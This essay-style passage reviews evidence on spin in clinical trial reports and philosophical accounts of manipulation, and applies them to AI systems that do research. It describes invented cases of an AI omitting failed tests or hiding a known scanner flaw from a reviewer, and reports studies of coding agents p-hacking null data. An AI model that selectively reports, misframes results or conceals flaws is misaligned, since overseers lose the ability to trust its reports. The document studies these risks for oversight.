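In these models, a reader's confidence can match the evidence only if she knows how many tests the author ran, how easily a useless method could have passed them, and how the author or anyone in between chose what to show her. She can't get any of this by reading the reported results more carefully. In medicine, a registry of trials supplies part of this information. At a company that uses AI systems for research, the software that runs the experiments could log every run, so that the head of research could count the runs without relying on the report. The log would protect her only if the AI systems couldn't run tests without logging them.

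The models leave out most of what authors do with words. In the models, a result affects readers the same way however the author phrases it and wherever it appears, so they can't explain why a reader with all forty rows of page seven in front of her might overlook the two that matter. They also assume that authors never lie about individual results.

The readers in these models also can't ask questions, request another test or punish an author later, which probably makes selection look safer for the author than it often is. If the head of research asks how many sets the system tested, it can no longer mislead her just by leaving things out, and has to tell her, visibly avoid the question or lie.

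## Spin in published trials and its effect on readers

An author who reports every result can still mislead readers through emphasis and wording. Medical researchers call this spin, meaning reporting that makes a study's findings look more favourable than its results justify, whether or not the authors intend it. Clinical trials are well suited to measuring spin because investigators usually name one primary outcome, the one that matters most to the trial's purpose, before they see the data. Anyone can later compare the result for that outcome with what the authors say they found.

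### How researchers identify spin

*Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (Boutron, Dutton and colleagues, 2010) sets out the best-known method for studying spin. It examines how the abstract and main text of randomised trials present a primary outcome that was not statistically significant. If the report of such a trial concludes that the treatment works, that conclusion must rest on something other than a significant primary outcome.

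Suppose a trial tests a drug for back pain. The primary outcome is pain after 12 weeks, and patients on the drug do not do significantly better than patients on a placebo. The investigators also measured eight secondary outcomes, and one of them, sleep, improved significantly. An abstract without spin might conclude:

> The drug did not significantly reduce pain at 12 weeks.

An abstract with spin might conclude:

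> The drug was well tolerated and significantly improved sleep in patients with back pain.

The second conclusion is true, and the authors may even have printed the pain result a few lines above it. They could also have spun the result by calling it an "encouraging" trend. If they had compared the drug with an older one, they could have claimed that the two work equally well. But a small trial can easily miss a real difference, so failing to find one doesn't show that the drugs are equivalent.

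Deciding what counts as spin takes judgement, so two people usually read each report independently. In *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports*, Khan, Lateef and colleagues (2019) measured how well their two readers agreed. Agreement ranged from 0.64 to 0.79 depending on the part of the report, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers also graded the spin in each conclusion. They rated it high if the trial's authors did not acknowledge the nonsignificant primary outcome, expressed no uncertainty and did not call for further trials. They generally rated it low if the authors acknowledged the result but emphasized the treatment's benefits.

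Under this method, only exaggeration in a treatment's favor counts as spin. An author who writes that the back-pain drug "does not work" may also be claiming too much, especially after a small trial.

Systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies, can contain spin too. In *A new classification of spin in systematic reviews and meta-analyses* (2016), Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues classified the types through several rounds of consensus, then asked members of Cochrane, an organisation that produces such reviews, to rank them by how likely they were to distort a reader's interpretation. The table gives the three types that members judged most severe. The examples come from an invented review of nine trials of the back-pain drug, which together show no clear effect on pain.

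| Type of spin | Example |
|---|---|
| Recommending a treatment for clinical practice without support from the results | "Doctors should consider this drug for patients with back pain." |
| Claiming a benefit in the title without support from the results | "An effective new treatment for back pain: a systematic review" |
| Reporting selectively, or overemphasising, analyses that favour the treatment | The abstract describes only the three trials in which sleep improved. |

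Recommendations probably rank high because a busy doctor can act on one without reading anything else.

In studies without random assignment, spin often consists of a causal verb. Researchers might find that people who take a supplement recover faster and write that it "facilitates" recovery, although healthier people may simply be more likely to take it. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017) describes a sample of 128 abstracts of nonrandomised studies, 53% of which used causal language.

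### How common spin is

Boutron and colleagues found spin in the abstract's conclusion for 42 of their 72 trials (58%). Other researchers who studied the same kind of trial have mostly found similar rates. Chiu and colleagues reviewed 35 reports on spin, five of which measured it in the abstracts of such trials. The rates in those five reports ranged from 40% to 68%, with a median of 60.5%.

Khan and colleagues examined 93 cardiovascular trials with nonsignificant primary outcomes, published in six leading journals. They found spin in 53 abstracts (57%) and 62 main texts (67%). Most of it was mild, and only five abstracts had a conclusion with a high level of spin, so the 57% is not evidence that most of these authors hid a failed trial.

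Singstock, Abdul Khader and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials*, report a lower rate for treatments of myeloma, a blood cancer. They found spin in 25 of 71 trials (35%). But they included successful trials, whose authors have less to explain away. Among the 22 trials with a nonsignificant primary outcome, 14 had spin (64%), compared with 9 of the 46 trials with a significant one (20%). (The other three trials stopped too early to assess, and two of those had spin.)

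The comparison also includes two smaller fields. In *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2023) found one of the highest rates of spin. Won, Kim and colleagues (2019) studied acupuncture in *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin*.

| Study | Trials examined | Where they looked | With spin |
|---|---|---|---|
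| Boutron and colleagues (2010) | 72 nonsignificant, any field | Abstract conclusion | 42 (58%) |
| Khan and colleagues | 93 nonsignificant, cardiovascular | Whole abstract | 53 (57%) |
| Won and colleagues | 78 nonsignificant, acupuncture | Abstract conclusion | 44 (56%) |
| Guo and colleagues | 51 nonsignificant, children's dentistry | Abstract results and conclusion | 40 (78%) |
| Singstock and colleagues | 71 of any result, myeloma | Whole report | 25 (35%) |

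Different definitions of spin explain some of the variation. Guo and colleagues counted an abstract as spun if it featured one significant primary outcome and passed over others that were not significant. Velde, van Heteren and colleagues (2021), in *Spin in Published Reports of Tinnitus Randomized Controlled Trials*, found spin in 75% of trials, using a broad definition that also covered trials with significant results.

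The studies with the lowest and highest rates of spin in Chiu and colleagues' review differed even more in what they measured. The lowest rate, 9.7%, was the share of lung cancer trials whose abstracts drew conclusions at odds with the results. The highest, 100%, came from ten trials of implantable heart defibrillators, where researchers counted various rhetorical practices. All ten reports failed to mention that patients in ordinary care would probably benefit less than patients in the trial, an omission that is much easier to commit than a false conclusion.

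In the myeloma trials, the count of trials with spin depends heavily on the definition. Singstock and colleagues judged that the conclusion matched the primary outcome in 63 of the 71 trials. At most eight of the 25 trials with spin had a conclusion that didn't match, so at least 17 had spin despite a matching one. A stricter definition that counted only mismatched conclusions would have missed these trials.

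Industry funding does not seem to explain much of the spin in published trials. When Chiu and colleagues combined seven reports covering 1,110 studies, industry-funded studies were 1.08 times as likely to have spin as the others, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.34. In the myeloma trials, spin was more common with purely nonprofit funding (8 of 12 trials) than with full or partial industry funding (14 of 54), but the nonprofit trials had also missed their primary outcome more often. After adjusting for several such differences, Singstock and colleagues found that only a nonsignificant primary outcome still predicted spin.

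### Experiments on readers

Boutron, Altman and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, tested whether spin changes what experts believe. They selected 30 published abstracts of cancer trials, each with a nonsignificant primary outcome and spin in its conclusion, and rewrote them to remove the spin. They then randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read an abstract, half in the original version and half in the rewritten one.

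These readers should have been hard to mislead, because they were corresponding authors of trial reports, trial investigators and reviewers of French national grants. They did not know the experiment's hypothesis. Most worked in Europe or North America, according to The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*.

Spin in the original abstracts included failing to identify the primary outcome, reporting its result incompletely, focusing on a subgroup with a significant result, leaving out safety data and using favourable wording. The clinicians answered five questions on a scale from 0 to 10.

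| Question | With spin | Without spin | Difference | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would the treatment benefit patients? | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.71 | 0.030 |
| How rigorous was the method? | 4.5 | 5.1 | −0.59 | 0.034 |
| Do you want to read the full article? | 5.1 | 4.3 | 0.77 | 0.029 |
| How important is the study? | 4.6 | 4.9 | −0.38 | 0.18 |
| Would another trial be interesting? | 4.8 | 4.2 | 0.64 | 0.061 |

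Spin made the treatment look slightly better, but both groups leaned towards thinking that it would not help patients. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from 0.07 to 1.35 points, so the true effect could be negligible or about twice the estimate.

The published abstract appears to misprint another interval. It gives the interval for the difference in rigour as −1.13 to 0.05, which includes zero and so conflicts with the P value of 0.034. The upper limit should almost certainly be −0.05, which would put the estimate of −0.59 exactly in the middle. Chiu and colleagues' review repeats the printed figure.

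Oddly, the clinicians trusted the method less but the treatment more. They may have noticed that something was missing, such as a clearly stated primary outcome, and marked the trial down for it. But it is harder to work out what the missing information would have shown, and they could still see the favourable results. If so, a reader's suspicion is poor evidence that she has corrected for the omission that caused it.

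The clinicians' greater interest in the full article might protect them somewhat. A clinician who reads on can find the primary outcome and change her mind, but she may also find more spin, since two thirds of the main texts in Khan and colleagues' sample had some. The experiment ended with the abstract, so we don't know which would happen more often. It also can't separate the effect of missing information from that of wording, because the original abstracts had both problems.

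Patients seem easier to sway. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news* (2019), Boutron and colleagues gave 900 patients and caregivers from an online community a news story about a drug, either with its original spin or rewritten without it. They ran a separate experiment for each stage of research and asked participants to rate how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, again from 0 to 10.

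Spin raised the average rating from 5.8 to 7.5 for stories about preclinical studies, which come before tests on patients. It raised ratings from 5.8 to 7.6 for early trials without random assignment, and from 4.9 to 7.2 for large late-stage trials. These effects are two to three times as large as the one on cancer clinicians. But journalists may put far more spin into a story than researchers put into an abstract, so the patients were not necessarily that much more gullible.

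Spin doesn't always work on doctors. Shinohara and colleagues (2017), in *Influence of overstated abstract conclusions on clinicians*, ran a similar experiment with more than 500 primary care physicians in Japan. Compared with physicians who read a sober conclusion, those who read an overstated one did not rate the treatment as significantly more beneficial, and they rated the conclusion as less valid. Perhaps readers can easily discount an overstated conclusion when the results are a few lines above it. That would have been harder with the cancer abstracts, which often obscured the results as well. Differences between the readers or the trials could also explain the conflicting findings.

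### How much skill spin takes

Some authors spin their results on purpose. Chiu and colleagues describe an internal email about trials of gabapentin, a drug sold by Pfizer. Two of the five studies being compared made the overall results look bad, and the writer asked how to "make it sound better than it looks on the graphs". The subject line was "spinning Serpell", a reference to the lead investigator.

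But researchers seldom have access to such emails. According to Yavchitz and colleagues, Richard Horton brought the word "spin" into the medical literature to mean "the conscious and unconscious tricks of authorial rhetoric". Most later definitions also disregard motive. An author who has worked on a drug for ten years may sincerely find a nonsignificant trend encouraging, and a careless author may have forgotten which outcome was primary. So we can't tell from a rate of 57% how many authors were trying to mislead, let alone how good they would be at it.

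People can also pass on spin by copying it. A press officer who trusts a trial's abstract, for example, can mislead thousands of readers without understanding the trial. *Misrepresentation of randomized controlled trials in press releases and news coverage* (Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues, 2012) compared trial reports with their press releases. Press releases were more than five times as likely to contain spin when the abstract's conclusion did.

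Spin does not seem to depend mainly on skill with words. In the myeloma trials, Singstock and colleagues found it in 8 of 35 reports that acknowledged a medical writer (23%) and in 17 of 36 that did not (47%). This comparison is unadjusted, and most of the trials with a medical writer had industry funding, which in this sample was associated with success on the primary outcome. Good writers might also produce spin too subtle for reviewers to recognise. Still, the most common kinds of spin in these reports were simple ones, optimistic wording (20 trials) and emphasis on secondary outcomes (12 trials). One team called its regimen an important option for patients although the result for its primary outcome was far from significant (P = 0.477).

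This evidence partly supports and partly weakens the argument that skill at convincing experts supplies much of what it takes to mislead an overseer. It supports the idea that honest and misleading papers use the same techniques. But if careless or merely hopeful authors can shift the views of experienced clinicians, misleading people a little may take so little skill that a system could do it long before it was good at research. The experiments are much weaker evidence about whether skilled spin could mislead people a lot. Nobody in them was trying to write the most misleading abstract possible, and the readers who saw spin still gave the treatment only 3.6 out of 10.

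The experiments also gave readers only an abstract or a news story. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews trials itself when it decides whether to approve a drug. Chiu and colleagues describe a study that compared 16 trials of antidepressants for anxiety with the FDA's reviews. In three cases, the published article had spin and the FDA had judged the trial's results questionable or negative.

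### Trial registration as a remedy

Investigators should file a trial's public registry entry, which names its primary outcome, before they enrol anyone. If the back-pain investigators had registered pain as their primary outcome, they could not have pretended that the trial was about sleep without leaving evidence of the change.

Won and colleagues tested how well registration prevents outcome switching in 322 acupuncture trials published between 2013 and 2017. Only 74 of the teams had registered in time, meaning no later than a month after enrolment began. Of these, 64 named a primary outcome in their paper, and 25 of those outcomes differed from the registered ones. The change favoured a significant result in 15 of the 25. Registration did not stop investigators from switching outcomes, but without the registry entries Won and colleagues could not have detected the switches.

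They then looked for spin in the trials with nonsignificant primary outcomes and found it in 13 of the 27 registered in time (48%), 14 of the 25 registered late (56%) and 17 of the 26 never registered (65%). This is the pattern we would expect if registration reduced spin, but the groups are very small. The rate was 17 percentage points lower in trials registered in time than in those never registered, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 9 points higher to 44 points lower. A study would need about 125 trials in each group to reliably detect a real difference of that size.

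Won and colleagues reasonably conclude that registration "might not be a perfect solution to spin", but their nonsignificant result doesn't prove that registration has no effect. Even a clear gap in spin wouldn't prove that registration caused it, because teams that registered in time also tended to randomise their patients more carefully and may have been more careful in general.

Registration also likely makes trials more apt to specify a primary outcome, a benefit these percentages leave out. Of the 187 unregistered trials, 128 never specified one, compared with 10 of the 74 registered in time. Won and colleagues couldn't check those trials for spin because there was no stated aim to compare with the conclusion. If researchers who don't specify a primary outcome are freer to feature whatever came out well, the figure of 65% may understate how common spin is among unregistered trials.

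Registration does more to prevent selective reporting than to prevent spin, because it specifies the primary outcome but not how authors describe the result. Singstock and colleagues therefore want editors to require that abstracts and conclusions state the result of the primary outcome, and that authors label secondary findings as exploratory. An editor could check this in a few minutes. Researchers are already testing language models as spin detectors, as in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* (2026). Requiring abstracts to state the primary result would catch the abstract about sleep, but not an author who reports the pain result accurately and then calls it encouraging.

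## Where legitimate persuasion ends

An author who reports a flat result accurately and then calls it encouraging has spun it. Whether she has also manipulated her readers depends on the definition of manipulation, which philosophers dispute. Four cases from the invented test of a method for training code-writing models show where their definitions lead to different answers.

1. The report opens with the fall in security holes from 12% to 7% on one set of tasks, and gives the two flat results in the next paragraph.
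2. The system tested the method on ten sets of tasks and found an improvement on one. The report describes only that one.
3. On another set, the share of programs with a hole fell from 12.0% to 11.6%, well within what luck would produce. The report gives both figures and calls the difference "a trend toward benefit".
4. A reviewer worries that the test problems leaked into the training data. The system checks thoroughly, finds no leak and explains this at length. It knows that its scanner, the program that counts the holes, can't detect one kind of hole that the method makes more common. It doesn't mention this, and expects the reviewer to be satisfied and stop looking.

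### Four definitions

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2015) calls an attempt to influence someone's choice manipulative to the extent that it fails to "sufficiently engage" the person's ability to reflect and deliberate. Without the word "sufficiently", a friend who described an option in a cheerful voice would count as a manipulator. On this view, manipulation comes in degrees and depends on whether the influence actually engaged the person's deliberation, regardless of whether she thinks it did.

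In one of Sunstein's test cases, which resembles the 30% headline of the invented drug trial, officials warn people that their risk of dying from heart disease will triple unless they change their behaviour. That would be a rise from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. Sunstein thinks it reasonable to call this manipulation, though a mild form that might be justified if it saved lives. He is more lenient about campaigns that stress potential losses rather than gains, because people can still work out the overall effect. Every description of a risk has some frame, so he can't be objecting to framing itself.

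Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence that subverts another person's power to decide. In *Technology autonomy and manipulation* (2019), they add that the manipulator targets and exploits weaknesses in how the person makes decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes their explanation that influence is hidden if the person isn't consciously aware of it and "couldn't easily become aware of" it. "Easily" matters in research, because a reader with the code and enough time could find almost anything. The usual objection to this definition is that nagging and guilt trips are manipulative but easy to notice. That is less of a problem for research papers, which seldom use such tactics.

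Robert Noggle, the philosopher who wrote the encyclopedia's article, defined manipulation in 1996 as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if the person concentrates on something less relevant to her choice. The last criterion is useful for judging research, because an author can misdirect a reader's attention without stating anything false. In 2025 Noggle revised his account, arguing that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, which can be either a faulty mental state or a choice against one's own better judgement. He uses the second kind of mistake to explain nagging.

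Philosophers who take this approach disagree about whose standard decides what is faulty. Noggle's 1996 version uses the influencer's. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers Noggle's the most significant account that defines manipulation by what the influencer intends. Other philosophers, such as Jason Hanna, use an objective standard instead. An author who sincerely mistakes random noise for a benefit may be a manipulator by Hanna's standard but not by Noggle's.

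The definition that matters most for testing AI systems comes from El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They call a model's output manipulative if it meets three conditions:

- It is likely to change or reinforce someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour.
- It does so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information.
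- It is likely to degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of the person's decision-making.

Rationally persuasive output meets the first condition too, but it works by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. El-Sayed and colleagues separate harm in the process of manipulation from harm in the outcome. For example, someone might give good reasons for feeding a child a nutritious meal that the child turns out to be allergic to. The outcome is bad, but nobody has subverted anyone's reasoning.

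Because this definition depends on an output's likely effects, evaluators can apply it without settling whether a language model has intentions. It is also demanding. El-Sayed and colleagues say that arguments in technical terms the audience can't understand veer towards manipulation, and by that standard many honest papers that non-specialists have to rely on would be suspect.

### Where the verdicts differ

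| Case | Fails to engage reflection (Sunstein) | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Faulty belief, emotion or attention (Noggle) | Likely effect of the output (El-Sayed and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading with the best result | No | No | No | No |
| Omitting nine failed tests | Yes | Yes | Yes, with one exception | Yes |
| "A trend toward benefit" | Mildly, if at all | Probably not | Only if the author sees no benefit | Probably |
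| Answering one worry so that a flaw stays hidden | Arguably | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

A defender of any of these definitions could dispute some of the entries. Leading with the best result seems acceptable, since something has to come first and the reader meets the flat results a paragraph later. But most of the verdicts in that row would change if the system put the fall in holes first because it knew that the head of research stops reading after one paragraph, although every word of the report would be the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against concluding that any deliberate use of an unavoidable influence is fine. Passengers on a crowded subway train can't help bumping into one another, but a man who uses the crush to bump a rival for a job out of the door has still wronged him.

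The exception for omitted tests is an author who is convinced that the method works and thinks the nine failures came from bad tests. She isn't trying to give anyone what she regards as a false belief, so she may fall outside Noggle's 1996 definition of manipulation. She may also fall outside Claudia Mills's definition, which the encyclopedia quotes too, because Mills's manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones, and this author thinks her one success is a good reason. She would still count as manipulative under an objective standard like Hanna's, because one success in ten is a worse reason than one success in one, even if the conclusion is true.

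The definitions differ most on the phrase "trend toward benefit." Both percentages are on the page, so the influence is hardly hidden, and a reader who compares them is deliberating. Under Noggle's 1996 definition, the verdict depends on what the author thought. Under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, the phrase misrepresents the result whether or not the author believes it, but to meet the definition it must also be likely to sway readers and damage their decisions. In the previous section's experiment, overstated conclusions did not noticeably sway the Japanese physicians who saw them, so even this verdict is only probable.

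The reply to the reviewer is the hardest case for a definition based on outputs. It consists of relevant facts and sound reasons, so it fits El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of rational persuasion. They list cherry-picking, including the omission of relevant information, among the mechanisms of persuasion, but a grader who didn't know about the scanner could not recognise the omission. Noggle can call the reply manipulative because it keeps the reviewer's attention on a smaller problem. The case is less clear for Sunstein, because the reviewer deliberates carefully, but about the wrong question. The same reply would have been good science if the system had not known about the flaw.

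This affects what tests of manipulation can find. Akbulut and colleagues built their evaluation on El-Sayed and colleagues' framework, but counted only eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, othering and maligning, making people doubt their surroundings, making people doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. They chose these eight, with advice from outside experts, as the most vital for tracking threats to people's deliberative autonomy. Cherry-picking is not on the list. Counting the same cues in research reports would probably turn up none in any of the four cases.

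Definitions based on intent have a different weakness: evaluators may be unable to tell whether an AI system intends anything. A system that earns a reward whenever the company adopts its methods might learn to write "trend toward benefit" without any plan to mislead. The encyclopedia describes several possible responses. One is that manipulation never required intent. Another, from Michael Klenk, defines manipulation as influence by someone who disregards whether the method reveals real reasons to the other person. A developer who was careless about what its system learned to do might also be responsible for the manipulation.

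Some linguists distinguish persuasion from manipulation by who benefits. *ChatGPT for President! Presupposed content in politicians versus GPT-generated texts* (Garassino, Brocca and Masia, 2025) defines persuasion as benefiting the speaker without harming the hearer, and manipulation as benefiting only the speaker while harming the hearer. This definition gives luck too large a role, because hiding nine failed tests would be mere persuasion if the method happened to work on the company's next model. Sunstein argues against such views with the example of a buyer who ends up enjoying a car that a salesman manipulated her into buying.

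### A publicity test

A simpler test is whether the reader would keep her belief if she saw every choice the author made, including the abandoned analyses, the rejected wordings and the reasons for both. If she would give it up, the belief depended on her not knowing how the author had persuaded her. Sunstein similarly observes that people who have been manipulated tend to feel used once they learn the full story.

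Leading with the best result passes, but omitting nine of ten tests clearly fails. On the earlier assumptions, where a method works on every set or on none, seeing the nine omitted results would take the head of research from 94% confident that the method works to almost certain that it doesn't, because a working method would hardly ever miss on nine sets out of ten. If she learned only that the system had run ten tests and reported a success, she would drop to 71% and still think the method probably works. So the imagined reader has to see the hidden results themselves, and a change in her confidence has to count even if she doesn't change sides. The "trend" passes only if the reader had already discounted the phrase rather than relied on it. The reply about leaked test problems fails badly, because the reviewer would learn both that the scanner has a blind spot and that the system hoped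 she wouldn't look for one.

An author can pass the test without having persuaded legitimately, because beliefs can outlast the evidence for them. Someone frightened by a "tripled" risk may stay frightened after seeing that it is 3 in 100,000. A better test is whether she would still have good grounds for the belief. Sunstein concludes that being transparent about manipulating someone can't justify it, though her consent can.

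An honest author can also fail the test. A reader who has never done research might lose faith in a sound result after finding out that the system had discarded two runs because a disk was full. The imagined reader therefore needs to know how research normally goes.

### How each side judges paltering

In *Artful Paltering* (2017), Todd Rogers and colleagues studied paltering, or misleading with true statements, through two pilot studies and six experiments, mostly about negotiation. One example is a negotiator whose company's sales have grown for ten years but will probably be flat next year. When the other side asks about next year, she says that sales have grown consistently for the past ten years. In one pilot study, more than half of the executives surveyed admitted to paltering in some or most of their negotiations. Many negotiators preferred it to stating a falsehood.

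The people who paltered tended to defend themselves by saying their statements were true. The people they misled focused more on the false impression, and once they learned the facts, they judged palterers about as harshly as liars. They were especially critical when the palter had answered a direct question. Paltering could get a negotiator a better deal than honesty did, but it made deadlock more likely and hurt the negotiator's reputation if the other side found out.

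The palterer and the person she misled seem to apply different standards: she checks her sentences one at a time, while the other person applies something like the publicity test. In the later book *Manipulation*, Sunstein sides with the person misled. He counts advertising a ticket at "just $199" without mentioning fees that bring it to $299 as deception without lying. If researchers and their readers differ in the same way, an author's sincere feeling that she has been honest is poor evidence that she hasn't misled anyone.

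The finding may not apply in quite the same way to research reports. Negotiators know that the other side wants a better price, whereas a head of research probably expects a report to help her decide, so she might judge a palter more severely. The paper also calls for some caution because Harvard revoked the tenure of Francesca Gino, a co-author, in 2025 after finding misconduct in her other work. She denies the allegations, and the findings did not concern this paper.

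### What scientists owe their readers

How harshly to judge a misleading paper depends on how candid scientists ought to be, and some philosophers think the usual standard is too strict. Haixin Dang and Liam Kofi Bright (2021) defend the claim in their paper's title, *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors*. In ordinary conversation, people arguably shouldn't assert things they don't believe or can't justify. Dang and Bright argue that applying this rule to the main claims of papers would damage science. They cite the physicist William Henry Bragg's research in the early twentieth century as successful work that broke the rule.

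Their deeper reason is that inquiry is collective. A field does better when some people develop and defend ideas that most of their colleagues doubt, and it would lose many of those ideas if researchers could publish only conclusions they already believed. On this view, a scientist who gives the training method a 40% chance of working could reasonably publish a paper concluding that it works. Other specialists would read the conclusion as a proposal for the field to examine.

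This argument applies only to conclusions, and specialists can discount an overconfident conclusion only if they know what the author did. So it doesn't excuse an author who hides nine failed tests or a broken scanner. It might excuse "a trend toward benefit", although that phrase partly describes the data. Mikkel Gerken, in *Scientific Testimony* (2022), also resists the argument's more permissive side, holding that a scientist addressing other scientists still needs scientific justification for a claim, with the amount depending on the context.

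The audience matters too. Competing papers can correct an overconfident claim, but the head of research has a single report, no paper arguing against it, and an hour to decide. If the system doesn't believe its own conclusion, that is among the most useful things it could tell her.

In *Epistemic Trust and the Ethics of Science Communication: Against Transparency, Openness, Sincerity and Honesty*, Stephen John (2018) argues that many non-experts have a false picture of how science works, so when they see the real process, they may reject claims they have good reason to accept. His main example is the 2009 leak of climate scientists' emails. Many people took a remark about a "trick" for presenting temperature data as an admission of fraud, but several inquiries found no fabrication. If John is right, full openness can leave people with less accurate beliefs.

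One reply is that secrecy makes such leaks worse. The emails were shocking partly because few outsiders had seen scientists talk that way, and people who discover that scientists kept things from them have some reason to doubt the rest of what scientists told them. Scientists could instead try to correct the false picture, but that may be slow, and John could fairly answer that the public has to make decisions in the meantime.

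Another reply is that his argument works only if the person who decides what to withhold is both right and well-meaning. An author can easily persuade herself that readers would only misunderstand the nine failed tests. The argument fails for an overseer, because her job is to find out whether the system deserves trust, and she can't do that if the system decides which facts would confuse her.

### Does the line separate skills?

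Most of these definitions classify persuasion by its intent, openness or effect. Sunstein's comes closest to classifying it by technique, because he says manipulators often target fast, automatic thinking rather than slow reflection. But even he judges frames by whether people can still reflect on them, which depends on the audience and the setting, so the same technique can be legitimate in one case and not in another. The order of results was legitimate until the system chose it for a reader who stops early. The reply about leaked test problems was legitimate if the system didn't know about the scanner.

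Several of the mechanisms that El-Sayed and colleagues map serve both rational persuasion and manipulation. They rate personalisation as low-risk, since fitting a sound argument to someone's concerns can be part of rational persuasion, but they note that it also makes manipulation more effective. Trust and rapport likewise make people more receptive to both good arguments and tricks.

Garassino and colleagues study presupposition, which presents something as already agreed. For example, a researcher who writes "The method's effect is largest in long programs" takes it for granted that the method has an effect. This just saves space if an earlier table established the effect, but otherwise readers may accept the claim without noticing that the paper hasn't shown it. Garassino and colleagues call presuppositions "potentially manipulative" when their content is questionable or false.

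A ban on manipulation would therefore leave most of a system's persuasive skill in place. A system that discloses the flaw in its scanner still has to predict what the reviewer will worry about and which evidence will satisfy her. So the worry about AI researchers can't be dismissed by arguing that persuasion and manipulation must need different abilities because they are morally different. This doesn't show that the abilities are the same. A locksmith and a burglar both need to open locks, and the legal difference is whether the owner agreed, but the burglar also needs to avoid being seen.

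The strongest objection is that some techniques have no honest use. El-Sayed and colleagues describe gaslighting as an attempt to destabilise another person's sense of reality, and say that manipulative strategies of this sort directly contradict the use of reason. Examples in research include inventing data, altering logs and giving a reviewer code that isn't what produced the results. If misleading an overseer requires techniques like these, a system could become very good at honest argument without practising them.

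Some of these techniques look purely dishonest only because their names imply an intent to deceive. Telling a colleague that she misread a log is a helpful correction if she did, but may be gaslighting if she read it correctly. Researchers routinely generate realistic fake data to test an analysis before running it on real measurements, but presenting the same data as real results would be fabrication.

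But this answer doesn't cover every technique. Honest work has no counterpart to editing a log to match a false report or keeping track of which falsehoods one has told to whom. So the definitions don't separate honest from dishonest skill in selection, emphasis, framing and anticipating objections, but maintaining a falsehood takes skills that honest work doesn't. An overseer could block some of the purely dishonest techniques by storing logs where the system can't edit them. That wouldn't have helped the reviewer who asked about leaked test problems, because everything the system told her matched the logs.

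## Language models as analysts and summarizers of research

The AI system that tested the training method is invented, but real systems already choose analyses, describe results and summarise other people's studies. Many researchers now hand their data to coding agents, which are language models that can read files, write code and run it. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from early 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of the economists among them, regularly used such agents. When a user hopes for a particular result, an agent that can run hundreds of analyses has many chances to select favourable findings and spin them, even if nobody asks it to.

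### Agents asked for a finding

Gunsilius and his co-authors gave four frontier agents simulated datasets in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". An agent that picked one test in advance would have had a 5% chance of a significant result. The agents reported a significant result in 54% to 98% of runs, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. By the earlier arithmetic, an analyst would have to run about 15 unrelated tests and report the best one to reach 54%, and about 41 to reach 88%.

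The agents were asked for something compelling, so these rates describe their behavior under mild pressure. Some agents tried to correct for the number of tests they had run, but Gunsilius and colleagues found that this didn't solve the problem, because the agents had looked at the data before deciding which tests to count.

Agents behaved less consistently on real data. When asked for the most statistically compelling result in a well-known minimum-wage dataset, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when that analysis looked favourable. Claude Sonnet 5.5 settled on the same analysis every time. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, yet chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. An agent's statement that it avoided p-hacking is therefore weak evidence that it did.

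The researchers' remedy relies on being able to reset an agent and run it again. They draw many random subsamples of the data and run the agent's original code on each to find the favourable ones, where that analysis looks at least as good as it did in the report. Fresh copies of the agent then analyse some of the subsamples from scratch. If they choose the original analysis on 60% of the favourable subsamples but only 30% of the time overall, the reported p-value is multiplied by the ratio of 2, so 0.03 becomes 0.06. In simulations, this correction lowered the false positive rate to nearly 5%.

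The method assumes that the agent describes its analysis accurately and judges correctly whether a rerun matches it, an assumption the researchers label "trust your agent". That may be reasonable for an economist using an agent as a tool, but an overseer can't assume it when she is trying to find out whether the agent misleads her.

### Agents given a belief

Giving a language model an opinion can be enough to steer its analysis. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave each agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a short paragraph stating a belief, such as one for or against the view that immigration weakens public support for welfare, and told it to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report. The experiment covered four questions, with 20 agents for each of two opposing beliefs.

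On the immigration question, agents with opposing beliefs tended to report effects in opposite directions. The gap between them was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views that had analysed the same data. When the researchers then shuffled the data to break any link between immigration and attitudes, the gap fell from 0.020 to 0.008 but did not disappear.

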